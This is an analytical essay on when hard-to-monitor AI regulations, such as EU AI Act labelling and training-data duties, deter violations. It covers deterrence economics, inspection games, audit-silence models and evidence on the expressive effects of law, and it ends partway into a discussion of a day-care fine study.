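# AI rules that cannot be monitored: when they change behaviour and when they do harm

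## What makes an AI rule hard to monitor

A rule is hard to monitor when its enforcer usually will not see violations, cannot prove them, or lacks the resources to look for them. The duty to declare cash income is a familiar example. Several rules that lawmakers have written or proposed for artificial intelligence (AI) are also hard to monitor, because much of what people do with AI happens in a chat window, on a company's servers or on a private machine. Three cases follow.

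A freelance journalist asks a chatbot for an article about her city's budget and publishes it under her own name without reading it. The law requires her to tell readers that a machine wrote it, but she doesn't.

A company that develops language models has copied a large collection of books. The publishers refused permission, and the refusal is legally binding. The company trains its next model on the books anyway, mixed with far more text from other sources.

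Suppose a statute forbids training a certain kind of model without a licence. A man trains one over several weeks on a few graphics processors in his basement and shows it to nobody.

All three will probably get away with it, but for different reasons.

### Three causes of low detection

The journalist's violation leaves no visible trace, and a reader who suspects that a machine wrote her article has little evidence besides the style. After a burglary somebody calls the police, but the article's readers don't know to complain because they don't know it should have been labelled.

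A developer leaves many traces, such as download logs, copies on disks and messages between engineers, but the company holds nearly all of them, and what outsiders can see is ambiguous. A model that recites a page of a novel may have trained on the novel, or on a thousand web pages that quote it. The difficulty here is therefore proving a violation. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical study of when a regulator can screen out non-compliant AI providers, argues that providers have room to evade rules because the regulator has to prove non-compliance while the provider has the information. Regulators could demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and a full account of the training procedure. Some policymakers have argued, however, that practical regulation must rely on black-box access, in which the regulator can only submit inputs to the system and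 observe the outputs.

A regulator could also accept weaker proof. That would catch more violators but produce more false positives, meaning compliant people or firms wrongly flagged as violators. The same study therefore counts a regulation as successful only if it deters the non-compliant without turning away too many legitimate firms.

The man in the basement is a different case, because he has bought hardware and uses electricity, and an officer with a warrant and some technical help could quite possibly establish what he did. He is hard to catch because searching enough basements to find him would intrude on many innocent households. Specialists in checking AI rules mostly don't address this case. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways for states to check each other's compliance, including security features inside AI chips,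 network monitors, whistleblower programmes and espionage. They limit all six to computing that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. Even at that scale, they expect the hardware methods to remain open to circumvention until research has advanced considerably. Whistleblowing needs the least preparation, but it depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are, so it offers little help against a man who works alone.

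Cost also limits the enforcement of rules on large companies. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the providers of the most general AI models in the EU, had 145 staff in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of the organisation SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 of them worked on enforcement, and that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That advice makes sense, and it need not lead to selective enforcement, in which only some of many violators are punished and they are chosen for reasons other than the seriousness of the violation. But an office with so few enforcement staff has to leave most of the providers it supervises unexamined. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, similarly describe enforcement across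 EU digital law as fragmented, chronically short of resources and open to political interference.

These cases can involve more than one obstacle. Even if somebody suspected the journalist, proof would be hard to find, and a thorough audit of the developer would be expensive. Which obstacle comes first still matters, because the remedies differ. A larger budget would help most with the basement, somewhat with the developer, and very little with the journalist, since a hundred inspectors reading her article would see no more than one would. In her case, somebody would first have to create a trace, for instance by adding a watermark, a signal built into the text that software can read to tell where the text came from.

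### The deterrence condition

Economists who study law enforcement reduce the violator's choice to a few quantities. The detection probability, p, is the chance that a given violation is found, proved and punished. The penalty, F, is what the violator then pays. Multiplying the two gives the expected penalty, p × F. On the other side stands the cost of complying, c, which covers money and time and also any advantage that the person gives up by obeying. Someone who cares only about these amounts, and who has no special fear of risk, complies when

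c < p × F.

This is the deterrence condition: the expected penalty must exceed the cost of complying.

Suppose an honest label would cost the journalist 200 euros, perhaps because editors pay less for machine-written work, and the fine for leaving it out is 10,000 euros. Then the fine gives her a financial reason to label only if p, the chance of being caught, exceeds 200 / 10,000, or 2 percent. If the authorities catch three unlabelled articles in a hundred, the expected penalty is 300 euros and she does better to label. If they catch one in a hundred, the expected penalty is 100 euros, so she saves 100 euros on average by not labelling.

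Two percent sounds easy to reach. But p is a product of several chances, and every one of them has to hold up:

p = (chance of finding the violation) × (chance of proving it, once found) × (chance of punishing it, once proved).

An authority that finds one violation in five, proves a quarter of those and fines half of the proven violators has a p of 2.5 percent, just enough to keep the journalist labelling. If it fines only a third of them, p falls below 1.7 percent and she stops. Where proof is nearly impossible, as it may be with the developer's books, better methods of finding suspects barely raise p, because the chance of detection is multiplied by a chance of proof close to zero.

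False positives also weaken deterrence. If a compliant person runs a risk f of paying the same fine by mistake, the expected cost of compliance is c + f × F, while the expected cost of violation is still p × F. The condition for deterrence becomes c < (p − f) × F. If f is 1 percent, p must be above 3 percent for honesty to cost the journalist less than violation. A detector that raises p and f by equal amounts doesn't improve deterrence, but it does mean more innocent people are fined.

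People deciding whether to comply don't know p, so they act on the perceived detection probability, which is the chance of punishment as they believe it to be. If the journalist believes that publishers run every article through a reliable detector, she may label scrupulously even in a country where no official has ever opened a case. People can also underestimate p, and then a well-funded inspectorate deters fewer of them than its record would justify.

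*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts reputational loss as well as fines in its example of a firm that holds personal data under Indian law. Proper safeguards cost the firm 100 million rupees a year. If it skimps on them and the regulator catches it after a data breach, it pays a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and loses another 1 billion through damage to its reputation. Complying is therefore cheaper on average whenever the combined chance of a breach and of punishment for it exceeds about 2.9 percent (100 million / 3.5 billion). The book puts that chance at 15 percent, well above the threshold, and concludes that compliance now depends on the regulator's capacity to detect violations rather than on the size of the fine.

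The conclusion seems right for fines of that size, but the 15 percent is illustrative, not measured. It also applies to an unusually visible kind of failure, since the victims of a data breach often find out about it. For an unlabelled article or a basement training run, there is no obvious reason to expect p to be near 15 percent, or even 2.9 percent.

### What EU law now requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains two sets of duties that resemble the first two cases, and it sets large fines for breaching either.

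One set of rules concerns labels. Article 50 of the Act requires providers of AI systems to mark what their systems generate in a form that software can read, and requires people who use AI professionally to label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. The journalist's article would count as one of those texts if an authority could show that nobody had reviewed it. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gave providers four more months to add machine-readable marks to output from systems already on the market. That period ended on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

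The other set falls on providers of general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots and similar products. Among other things, these providers must publish a training-data summary, which describes the content they used to train the model. The duty took effect in August 2025, but *Article 111* of the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines only since 2 August 2026.

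Neither set of duties is aimed at the man in the basement. A rule for him would probably be a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a legal duty or ban applies.

The maximum fine for both sets of rules is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For general-purpose models, the Commission imposes it under *Article 101* in the European Commission's consolidated text. For labels, Article 99, part of *Chapter XII* of the Act, sets the maximum, and mainly national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Article 101 also lets the Commission fine a provider that withholds information, supplies misleading information or denies access to a model, which partly solves the problem of proof. Baker and Kulp's group recommend a similar approach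 for international agreements, in which the rules can make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself when inspectors cannot establish the underlying one.

With these ceilings in place of the invented 10,000 euros, the deterrence condition gives very different results for large and small violators. Christoph estimates that 3 percent of turnover would be more than 9 billion euros for Alphabet, Google's parent company. With a fine of 9 billion, a 1 percent probability of detection is enough to deter any violation that saves the company less than 90 million euros. For small and medium-sized enterprises, however, Article 99 caps the fine at the lower of the two figures. If the journalist counts as a small business and turns over 40,000 euros a year, she risks a fine of at most 1,200 euros. Her label still costs 200 euros, so the detection probability p would have to exceed 16.7 percent to deter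 her. Fairness is a good reason to treat small businesses more leniently, but the lower cap means that the Act needs the highest detection probability where detection is hardest.

All of this uses the maximum fine as F, but actual fines will often be lower. Under *Chapter XII*, the authorities must consider the gravity of the infringement, what the violator gained by it, and how it came to light, in particular whether the violator reported it. Member States must also tell the Commission every year what fines they have imposed. Those reports will show the number of punishments, but calculating p also requires the number of violations, which nobody knows when a rule is hard to monitor.

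### Two questions and four views

Most hard-to-monitor rules would have no effect if the deterrence condition fully explained firms' behaviour, but firms may respond to something besides the current value of p × F. Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had legal duties that the Commission had no power to enforce. Yet before that period began, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had all signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet those duties, while Meta had declined. This is weak evidence, since signing a code is not the same as complying with it, and every signatory knew when fines would become possible.

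When does a rule with a low p still change what people do? When does it do harm, either because it is enforced against only an arbitrary few or because everyone else learns that they need not take the law seriously?

There are four competing views on when such rules change behaviour and when they do harm. On the deterrence view, a rule binds people only as far as they expect to be caught breaking it, so it changes almost nothing if would-be violators think they are very unlikely to be caught. Defenders of lightly enforced rules reply that law also has an expressive effect, meaning that it changes behaviour by showing people what conduct is right or socially expected, apart from any penalties. Critics of unenforceable rules hold that they are worse than useless, because they invite selective enforcement and lower people's respect for law in general. A more practical view is that the duty should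 be moved to where someone can check it, either by making a third party such as a bank or an employer report the relevant facts, or by enlisting a gatekeeper, a firm that the conduct must pass through and that can block it.

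## The view that a rule binds only as far as violators expect to be caught

On the deterrence view, the journalist, the developer and the man in the basement all comply only if the deterrence condition holds. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, revived the economics of law enforcement. Becker argued that offenders have much the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

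The view assumes only that fewer people offend when punishment becomes more likely or more severe, not that they calculate precisely. Becker pointed out that nearly all rival theories of crime share this assumption, though they leave open whether the effect is large or negligible.

### A large fine in place of frequent inspections

Even on this view, a low detection probability need not be fatal. The expected penalty is p × F, so a legislator who cannot raise p can raise F instead. Becker explained why that is tempting by writing society's loss from violations as

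L = D + C + b × p × F × O.

O is the number of violations, D is the harm they do minus what the violators gain, and C is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of punishment, where b is what society as a whole loses for each euro that the punishment costs the offender. For prison, b is above 1, because taxpayers pay for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner loses. For a fine, b is about zero, because the state receives what the offender pays.

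If the authority halves p and doubles F, the expected penalty stays the same. People who care only about the average outcome therefore commit as many violations as before, and neither D nor the last term changes. But C falls, because the authority needs fewer inspectors. The same argument applies at the new values, and Becker concluded that for such people the loss is smallest when p is close to zero and F is very high.

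Suppose journalists publish a million AI-written articles a year, and a 50-euro check shows for certain whether an article breaks the rule. A fine of 10,000 euros deters a journalist who would save 200 euros by breaking the rule only if the authority checks more than 2 percent of the articles, which costs about a million euros. Checking 1 in 10,000 costs only 5,000 euros, but the fine must exceed 2 million euros to deter the same journalist.

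Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, made the argument more exact. For violators who are neutral about risk, the best fine is the largest one they can pay. Governments should also leave some harmful violations undeterred, because the enforcement needed to prevent the last few would cost more than the harm it avoided. Polinsky and Shavell thought actual fines were too low by this standard. Fines for many offences are so small compared with what violators own that governments could double them and cut inspections without losing deterrence.

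### Where large penalties stop working

The journalist turns over 40,000 euros a year and cannot pay 2 million. If 40,000 is the most she can lose, a larger fine doesn't deter her any further, and the chance of catching her has to exceed 0.5 percent, fifty times the 1 in 10,000 that would be enough if she could pay the full fine. Polinsky and Shavell would use prison only after exhausting fines, because prison costs society much more. Few people would want to imprison anyone over a missing label anyway. Big companies can pay larger fines. A fine of 9 billion euros, roughly the maximum for Alphabet, would deter a violation that saves up to 900,000 euros even if the chance of being caught were 1 in 10,000, but training on books without paying for them could easily save more than that.

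Courts may also refuse to impose such heavy penalties. The AI Act requires penalties to be proportionate as well as dissuasive, and a 2-million-euro fine for a 200-euro saving is hard to defend as proportionate. Becker noted that society may object to the inequality when one violator loses everything and thousands of others pay nothing, and that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. Eighteenth-century English law prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but the courts seldom carried it out. Doubling a fine adds no deterrence if courts respond by convicting half as often. Polinsky and Shavell add that heavier penalties may lead violators to put more effort into avoiding detection. Chatbot users can do this with little effort by deleting their conversations.

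Large fines also frighten people who obey the law. Suppose a journalist who labels everything correctly still has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a wrongful fine, half the chance that a violator faces. The fine then has to double to 4 million euros to make up for these false positives. Honest journalists would face a small risk of ruin, and there may be far more of them than violators. Polinsky and Shavell found that people's dislike of risk can justify a substantially lower fine, even though the authority must then pay for more inspections.

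Finally, if a minor violation already carries the maximum fine, a worse one cannot carry a larger fine. A developer that faces the maximum for an incomplete training-data summary risks no additional fine by also destroying its download logs. Economists call the incentive to choose the less harmful offence marginal deterrence, and preserving it requires keeping penalties for lesser violations below the maximum. In some cases a moderate fine is still enough to deter minor violations, because inspectors who examine a developer's records for serious violations are likely to find minor ones too.

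### The evidence on certainty and severity

Becker's trade also assumes that a given percentage increase in F deters as much as the same percentage increase in p. Judges have long doubted this. Becker himself reported early estimates from American states, covering seven serious crimes, in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. Later research also supports the judges' view. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, cite a 2013 review by Daniel Nagin for the finding that the certainty of being caught is often a more reliable deterrent than greater severity. The field evidence on severity alone is mixed. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, list several studies that find an effect and several that don't.

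Becker's explanation was that offenders like risk. If the chance of being caught halves while the punishment doubles, the average penalty is unchanged, so only someone who prefers riskier gambles would offend more often. Polinsky and Shavell offer a more ordinary explanation for prison. Much of the disgrace comes in the first months, and people give less weight to years far in the future, so doubling a sentence less than doubles how much they fear it. This explanation is weaker for fines, so it is risky to apply findings about prison to AI rules.

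The probabilities of being caught also differ. Polinsky and Shavell quote American arrest rates of about 14 percent for burglary and an estimate of 0.3 percent for drunk driving. We can infer little from rates like these about whether people respond to a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, or even notice it.

Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach tested whether people infer the probability of detection from the size of the penalty. Their 675 participants played in groups of three, and one member of each group could take about 9 euros meant for the German Red Cross. That person knew the penalty but not the detection probability, which another member chose. When participants rather than a computer set the penalties, they tended to pair heavier penalties with more detection. The potential takers didn't anticipate this, and their average estimate of the detection probability hardly changed with the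 penalty. A legislator who raises a maximum fine therefore shouldn't count on raising the perceived detection probability too. But the lowest detection rate was 25 percent, so the experiment doesn't show what people infer when detection is very rare.

### When inspectors respond to violators

So far the authority has chosen p and kept it fixed. In practice, inspectors respond to how much cheating they find. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, compared a person who might get caught in the rain with a driver who might get caught speeding. The rain doesn't depend on the person's decision, but police patrols respond to how many drivers speed. Tsebelis argued that treating the police like the weather leads to wrong conclusions about penalties.

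The standard model of this situation is the inspection game, which *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out in full. In the earlier example, the journalist saves 200 euros by not labelling her article and pays 10,000 if an inspector checks it. A check costs the authority 50 euros and always reveals a violation, and the authority values each violator it catches at 500 euros. Let q be the share of articles that inspectors check and v the share of journalists who violate the rule.

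- Violating and labelling are equally good for a journalist when 200 = q × 10,000, so q = 2 percent.
- Checking and not checking are equally good for the authority when v × 500 = 50, so v = 10 percent.

These two rates form the mixed equilibrium, in which both sides vary what they do and neither can gain by changing its rate. If more than 10 percent of journalists violated the rule, inspectors would gain from checking and do it more often, and journalists would start to label.

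If the fine doubles while checks stay at 2 percent, a violation costs 400 euros on average and saves 200, so journalists label. But inspectors then find too few violators to justify 50 euros a check, so they cut back. The two sides are in balance again only when inspectors check 1 percent of articles and 10 percent of journalists violate. The higher fine has halved inspections and left the violation rate unchanged. Making checks cheaper instead would lower the violation rate and leave the inspection rate unchanged.

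| Fine | Cost of a check | Value of catching a violator | Articles checked | Journalists violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | €50 | €500 | 2% | 10% |
| €20,000 | €50 | €500 | 1% | 10% |
| €10,000 | €25 | €500 | 2% | 5% |

This result depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. If they all held, legislators who want fewer violations should stop raising fines and instead make inspection cheaper or more rewarding for the inspectors.

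One assumption is that the authority gains nothing from the fine itself. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the inspector collects the fine, so a higher fine makes checking more attractive and violations fall. If the 10,000 euro fine were the authority's only gain from catching a violator, the violation rate in the example would be 50 / 10,000, or 0.5 percent, and doubling the fine would halve it.

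The game also assumes that the authority cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, discuss an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it. If a statute obliged the authority to check 2.1 percent of articles however few violations it found, every journalist in the example would do better to label. With a fine of 20,000, the legislature could then cut the required rate to 1.05 percent, so a higher fine could again replace some inspections, as Becker proposed. The commitment would be hard to keep because inspectors who find nothing year after year will look like a waste of money.

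Another assumption is that both sides know each other's payoffs and reason perfectly about them. Rauhut and Junker tested this with 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig, where some participants could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. A theft gained 5 points, and the penalty was either 6 or 25. In equilibrium, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent and left theft at 50 percent. Instead it reduced both, with a stronger effect on theft. Inspectors did relax when the penalty rose, as Tsebelis predicted, but not enough to cancel the deterrent effect.

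Ishikawa and Fontanari replaced perfectly rational people with a finite population whose members copy others who are doing better. In this model, high penalties do tend to eliminate crime, but not when inspectors are extremely scarce compared with the people they oversee, as is usual with AI rules. If violations start out rare, the few inspectors soon do better by not checking, and all of them stop. Because people in the model can only copy what others already do, nobody starts checking again, and eventually everyone violates. Real authorities can resume inspections, so this extreme outcome is not a forecast, but it does illustrate how initial success can undermine a small inspectorate.

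### What firms learn when no audit comes

The basic inspection game is played only once. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), a published debate over Tsebelis's argument, Bianco objected that the model should let the two sides meet repeatedly. Firms can then learn from the inspector's record, and a record of inactivity can be damaging even when the inspector is trying hard.

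*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know what kind of inspector it faces. A functioning inspector can audit more often by making more effort. A constrained one lacks the staff or powers to do so and audits at a low fixed rate. The firm sees whether an audit takes place but not how much effort the inspector makes.

In one of Lukyanov's numerical examples, a functioning inspector carries out an audit in 80 percent of periods if it tries its hardest and in 20 percent if it doesn't, while a constrained inspector does so in 2 percent. The firm initially thinks the two kinds are equally likely, so if it assumes that a functioning inspector would try its hardest, it puts the chance of an audit at 41 percent. The firm gains 1 unit from a violation that goes undetected and loses 4 if it is detected, and an audit detects nine violations in ten. A firm that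 considers only the current period will therefore violate the rule if it puts the chance of an audit below about 22 percent.

Suppose a year passes without an audit. This is far more likely if the inspector is constrained, so the firm now puts the probability of that at 83 percent, and its expectation of an audit falls to 15 percent. After a second year without an audit, it falls to 5 percent. The inspector's real capacity hasn't changed, and a functioning inspector may be doing all it can, but the firm violates because it no longer believes the inspector is functioning. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. More effort helps only once it produces an audit. In the example, a single audit that finds nothing would raise the firm's expectation from 5 percent to about 51 percent, provided the firm still assumes maximum effort.

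A firm that cares about the future will comply for longer, because in this model detection ends its relationship with the inspector and all its later profits. Lukyanov proves that the firm will still violate the rule after enough missed audits in a row, but the proof gives only a loose upper bound on how many. For players who value next year at 90 percent of this year, it guarantees violation only after 575 missed audits, though violation could begin much sooner. The argument also requires that a constrained inspector audit less often than a functioning one that makes little effort. Otherwise a missed audit might indicate laziness rather than incapacity.

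A guaranteed minimum of audits weakens this process, because a year without an audit is less informative when even a constrained inspector audits fairly often. If the constrained rate in the example rises from 2 to 18 percent and the functioning inspector's maximum falls from 80 to 64 percent, the firm still starts out expecting an audit with a probability of 41 percent. After one year without an audit, it expects 32 percent instead of 15, and after two it expects 25 percent instead of 5. Its estimate falls just below 22 percent, the level at which a shortsighted firm violates, only after a third such year. Lukyanov proves the general version: with the same starting average and maximum effort, a higher minimum keeps the expected audit rate higher after any number of missed audits. Whether the two systems cost the same depends on how expensive it is to raise the minimum.

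If the guaranteed audit rate is above the level needed for deterrence, silence cannot undo that deterrence, because the firm expects at least that many audits whatever it believes about the inspector. A binding minimum would also commit the inspector to auditing, which the inspection game does not do. The AI Office, with its few dozen enforcement staff, could audit a fixed share of model providers every year, including those that nobody suspects, and tell providers that it does so.

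Such a guarantee is useful only where audits find violations. In Lukyanov's example, they find nine in ten. If they found fewer than one in five, even an audit every year would fail to deter a firm that considers only the current year. An inspector reading the journalist's unlabelled article could well find fewer than one in five.

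## The view that a rule can work with little enforcement

The deterrence view implies that the labelling rule won't affect the journalist if an inspector who reads her article cannot tell that a machine wrote it. Defenders of lightly enforced rules think this overlooks other reasons for obeying the law. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Robert Cooter argued that a law can change what people want by marking some conduct as undesirable. The legal scholar Richard McAdams holds that a law can change people's behaviour without changing what they want, by changing what they expect of each other. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled people who care what others infer about their character. In their model, a law affects behaviour when it changes what an act reveals about the person.

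These arguments add to the deterrence condition. A journalist who breaks the rule may feel guilty, and people whose opinion she values may find out and think less of her. Let g be what she would pay to avoid the guilt, D what she would pay to avoid the disapproval, and s the chance that those people find out. She complies when

c < p × F + g + s × D.

If labelling costs her 200 euros and the expected penalty is 100, she will label only if guilt and disapproval together add more than 100 euros to the cost of not labelling. Suppose she would pay 500 euros to keep her colleagues' good opinion, and there is a one in ten chance that they find out she left the label off. Disapproval then adds 50 euros, so she labels only if she would pay more than 50 euros to avoid the guilt.

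An expressive effect works by raising g, s or D, or by lowering c. None of these depends directly on what inspectors can see. For example, a colleague at the next desk may know exactly how the article was written even if an inspector cannot tell.

### How a law's message could change conduct

People can learn from a law what others think. Nadler (2017), in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, illustrates McAdams's argument with a seat belt law, from which drivers learn that legislators consider driving without a belt dangerous and that other people probably disapprove of it. A labelling law could similarly persuade the journalist that unlabelled articles mislead readers, which raises g, or that readers mind, which raises D. *How Laws Affect the Perception of Norms*, by Galbiati, Henry and colleagues, provides some evidence for this mechanism. It found that Britain's Covid lockdown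 drastically changed what people took to be the norm on social distancing, mostly by informing them. But almost everyone in Britain must have known about the lockdown, while a freelancer who has never heard of Article 50 can't learn anything from it. Nadler notes that people often know little about the rules that apply to them and assume that the law is what they think it ought to be.

Law can also help people coordinate. Two drivers approaching a crossing both want to avoid a collision, and a stop sign lets each predict what the other will do, so obeying it is in their interest even if no police officer is watching. This works only where people want to fit in with what others do. Publishers might want a common label that readers recognise, and using it would then become more attractive as more of them adopted it. But if forbidden books improve a model, a developer gains from training on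 them whether or not its rivals do, so merely announcing a rule doesn't make it in the developer's interest to abstain.

A third mechanism is that a law gives ordinary people the confidence to object when someone breaks it. A "no smoking" sign lets non-smokers confront a smoker with the law on their side, and smokers who expect this may not light up. Cooter gave two examples. Such signs supposedly cleared the air in American airports, and many dog owners in Berkeley apparently began to clean up after their dogs although the city hardly enforced its law. Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, objected that these were anecdotes. Nobody had checked whether Berkeley's streets were already getting cleaner before the law, or whether streets were also getting cleaner in San Francisco, which had no such law.

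The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has a more basic objection, that a law which works through other people's disapproval is merely "outsourcing its coercive power to private actors". Nadler replies that nearly all social life would be coercive by that standard. Either way, private people also have to notice a violation before they can object. People at the next table will notice a smoker, but the journalist can easily hide her chat window from her readers.

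Finally, organisations may adopt a legal rule as their normal procedure. Nadler points to people who want to do things correctly, such as a contractor who asks whether she needs a business licence. A newspaper's lawyers might add a compulsory question about AI to the form that staff use to submit articles. A staff writer then complies by filling in the form honestly and can break the rule only by lying to her employer. The form also works if she doesn't know the law. This mechanism may be the most relevant one for large AI companies, but the evidence for it is thin, because Nadler gives examples and no measurements.

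### Whether illegality makes an act look worse

It is hard to show that a law changes people's views of right and wrong, because legislators often ban what people already condemn. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) avoids this problem by studying laws that set a numerical threshold. Selling alcohol to someone a month under 18 is hardly more harmful than selling it to someone a month over 18. If people judge the two sales very differently, the law is the likely cause.

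About 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China read short stories about someone on one side or the other of a legal limit, and rated how socially appropriate the conduct was. They could win money by giving the same answer as most other participants in one version of the task, or by guessing the most common opinion in a separate group in another. Both methods rewarded people for reporting what they thought others approved of, which is what the researchers meant by a social norm.

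An earlier version, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), gives detailed results for about 5,800 people in the United Kingdom and China. Participants chose from four evenly spaced ratings, from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate). In the British samples of the main experiment, crossing the legal line lowered the average rating by between 0.78 and 1.14, more than one step on the scale, for sex with someone near the age of consent, alcohol sales to a teenager and undeclared cash at customs. For drink-driving and speeding, the drop was about half as large in the general population, and among students the drop for speeding was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

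To test whether any number in a story would produce such a drop, Lane and colleagues added invented limits, such as the 75 miles per hour proposed in a petition to raise the motorway speed limit from 70. In seven of ten tests, the invented limit made no significant difference, and in only one did it matter as much as the legal limit. *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023) also found generally strong effects of legality among about 4,000 people in Florida and Texas.

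Lane and colleagues explain the drop with a model based on Bénabou and Tirole's work. Suppose journalists differ in what they would pay to avoid misleading readers, spread evenly from 0 to 400 euros, and leaving out the label saves each of them 200 euros. Without a law, everyone who would pay less than 200 euros leaves it out. A colleague who sees an omission can then estimate that the journalist would pay about 100 euros, the average for that group. If a law adds an expected penalty of 100 euros, only those who would pay less than 100 euros leave out the label, so the colleague's estimate falls to 50 euros and the same omission suggests a less considerate person.

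This simplified example leaves out journalists' concern for their own reputation when they decide, which the full model includes. In both versions, the change in reputation depends on enforcement. With an expected penalty of 2 euros, the colleague's estimate falls only from 100 to 99. In the full model, a conviction can damage a person's reputation even without a fine, but this effect disappears if p is zero. So this mechanism does little for a rule whose violators are almost never caught, though a law could still inform or coordinate people.

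The experiments only partly support this view. Effects were generally weaker among participants who thought violations were hard for the authorities to measure or were often accidental. The evidence that police tolerance weakens the effects was less clear.

Lane and colleagues measured norms rather than conduct, and no participant had an opportunity to break a law. The stories stated exactly what someone had done and made clear that this person knew the limit. In the extended condition, D is the disapproval that a known violator faces, and the experiments suggest that illegality can raise it. They don't show how often anyone finds out about a violation, or whether the prospect of disapproval is enough to make people comply.

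### What people do under unenforced laws

Depoorter and Tontrup (2023), in *Aspirational Laws in Action*, observed behaviour in a bistro shortly after Germany restricted smoking in public places. The bistro could legally allow smoking in its second room if it put up a sign. On some days the researchers had the sign removed, which made smoking there illegal, but the staff still provided ashtrays and never asked anyone to stop.

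The air contained about a fifth less smoke under the unenforced ban, and 71 percent of non-smoking groups shared the room with somebody smoking, compared with 90 percent when smoking was legal. Some smokers apparently complied or smoked less, but most non-smokers were still exposed to smoke. The researchers saw no one frown at a smoker, cough pointedly or complain, so there is no direct evidence that private objections caused the improvement.

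The ban also had a drawback. Non-smokers stayed 54 minutes on average when it applied and 66 when smoking was legal, and spent about 6.80 euros instead of 10.15. Depoorter and Tontrup concluded that the ban gave non-smokers a right, and that they minded seeing others ignore it. Dislike of the smoke itself does not explain the difference, since there was less smoke under the ban and non-smokers' views on smoking hardly differed. Readers with a legal right to AI labels might similarly resent an unlabelled article that would not otherwise have bothered them. That resentment could lead to pressure for better enforcement, but it could also just leave people worse off.

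The study covered one bistro, and each version of the rule was in force on only three days. It collected 244 observations, but a single day with unusually heavy smokers could still have affected the smoke readings considerably. The study is better evidence that a ban can have some effect without enforcement than of how large that effect is.

Voting laws provide evidence from many more people. Funk studied Swiss cantons that made voting a legal duty and fined non-voters a token amount, usually one franc, worth less than a dollar. Four of the five cantons with such fines later abolished both the duty and the fine. Funk compared turnout in national elections between 1951 and 1999 and estimated that abolition reduced it by 6 to 10 percentage points on average.

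A one-franc saving can hardly explain that. Cantons also introduced postal voting, which spared people a trip to the polling station, but Funk found no significant increase in turnout. Some people seem to have voted because of the duty itself. The published version, *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?* (Funk, 2007), reaches the same main conclusion.

The average is based on four legal changes, and the estimates for them differ widely. Turnout fell by 16 to 18 points in Aargau but did not change significantly in Zurich. In St Gallen, turnout had fallen sharply before the duty ended, so some of the estimated effect there may reflect an existing decline. Leaving out Aargau and giving larger cantons more weight reduces the average effect to about 3 points, which is no longer statistically significant.

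In a newer case, the Indian state of Karnataka made voting compulsory in local elections in 2015 without penalties. Turnout in village elections rose by 6.5 to 14 points, according to the University of Georgia's *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout*. Shane Singh, who co-wrote the Karnataka study, has also compared compulsory voting laws with and without penalties. The University of Georgia's *Enforcement key to mandatory voting* reports that the laws raised turnout by nearly 20 points when people faced a credible threat of punishment and by 8 to 10 when they didn't. The size of the penalty made no visible difference, but turnout started to decline when enforcement ended. Singh concluded that keeping turnout high over time requires credible enforcement.

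Unlike with most hard-to-monitor conduct, the Swiss authorities knew who had not voted and sent them a bill, so p was close to 1 and only F was tiny. Funk suggests that the yearly bill may also have reminded people of their duty. The Swiss result therefore shows that people obey some laws even when p × F is far below c, but it provides little evidence about violations that nobody can see.

### When a small penalty backfires

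*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) suggests that adding a token fine can make compliance worse. The study counted how many parents collected their children late at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four served as a comparison. More parents came late once there was a fine, and lateness did not fall back after the centres dropped it.

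The title gives the researchers' explanation. Before the fine, a late parent was imposing on a teacher who had to stay behind. Afterwards, the parent could think of the extra time as a service that cost 10 shekels. A fine increases violations in this way if it reduces guilt and disapproval by more than it adds in expected penalties:

fall in (g + s × D) > p × F.

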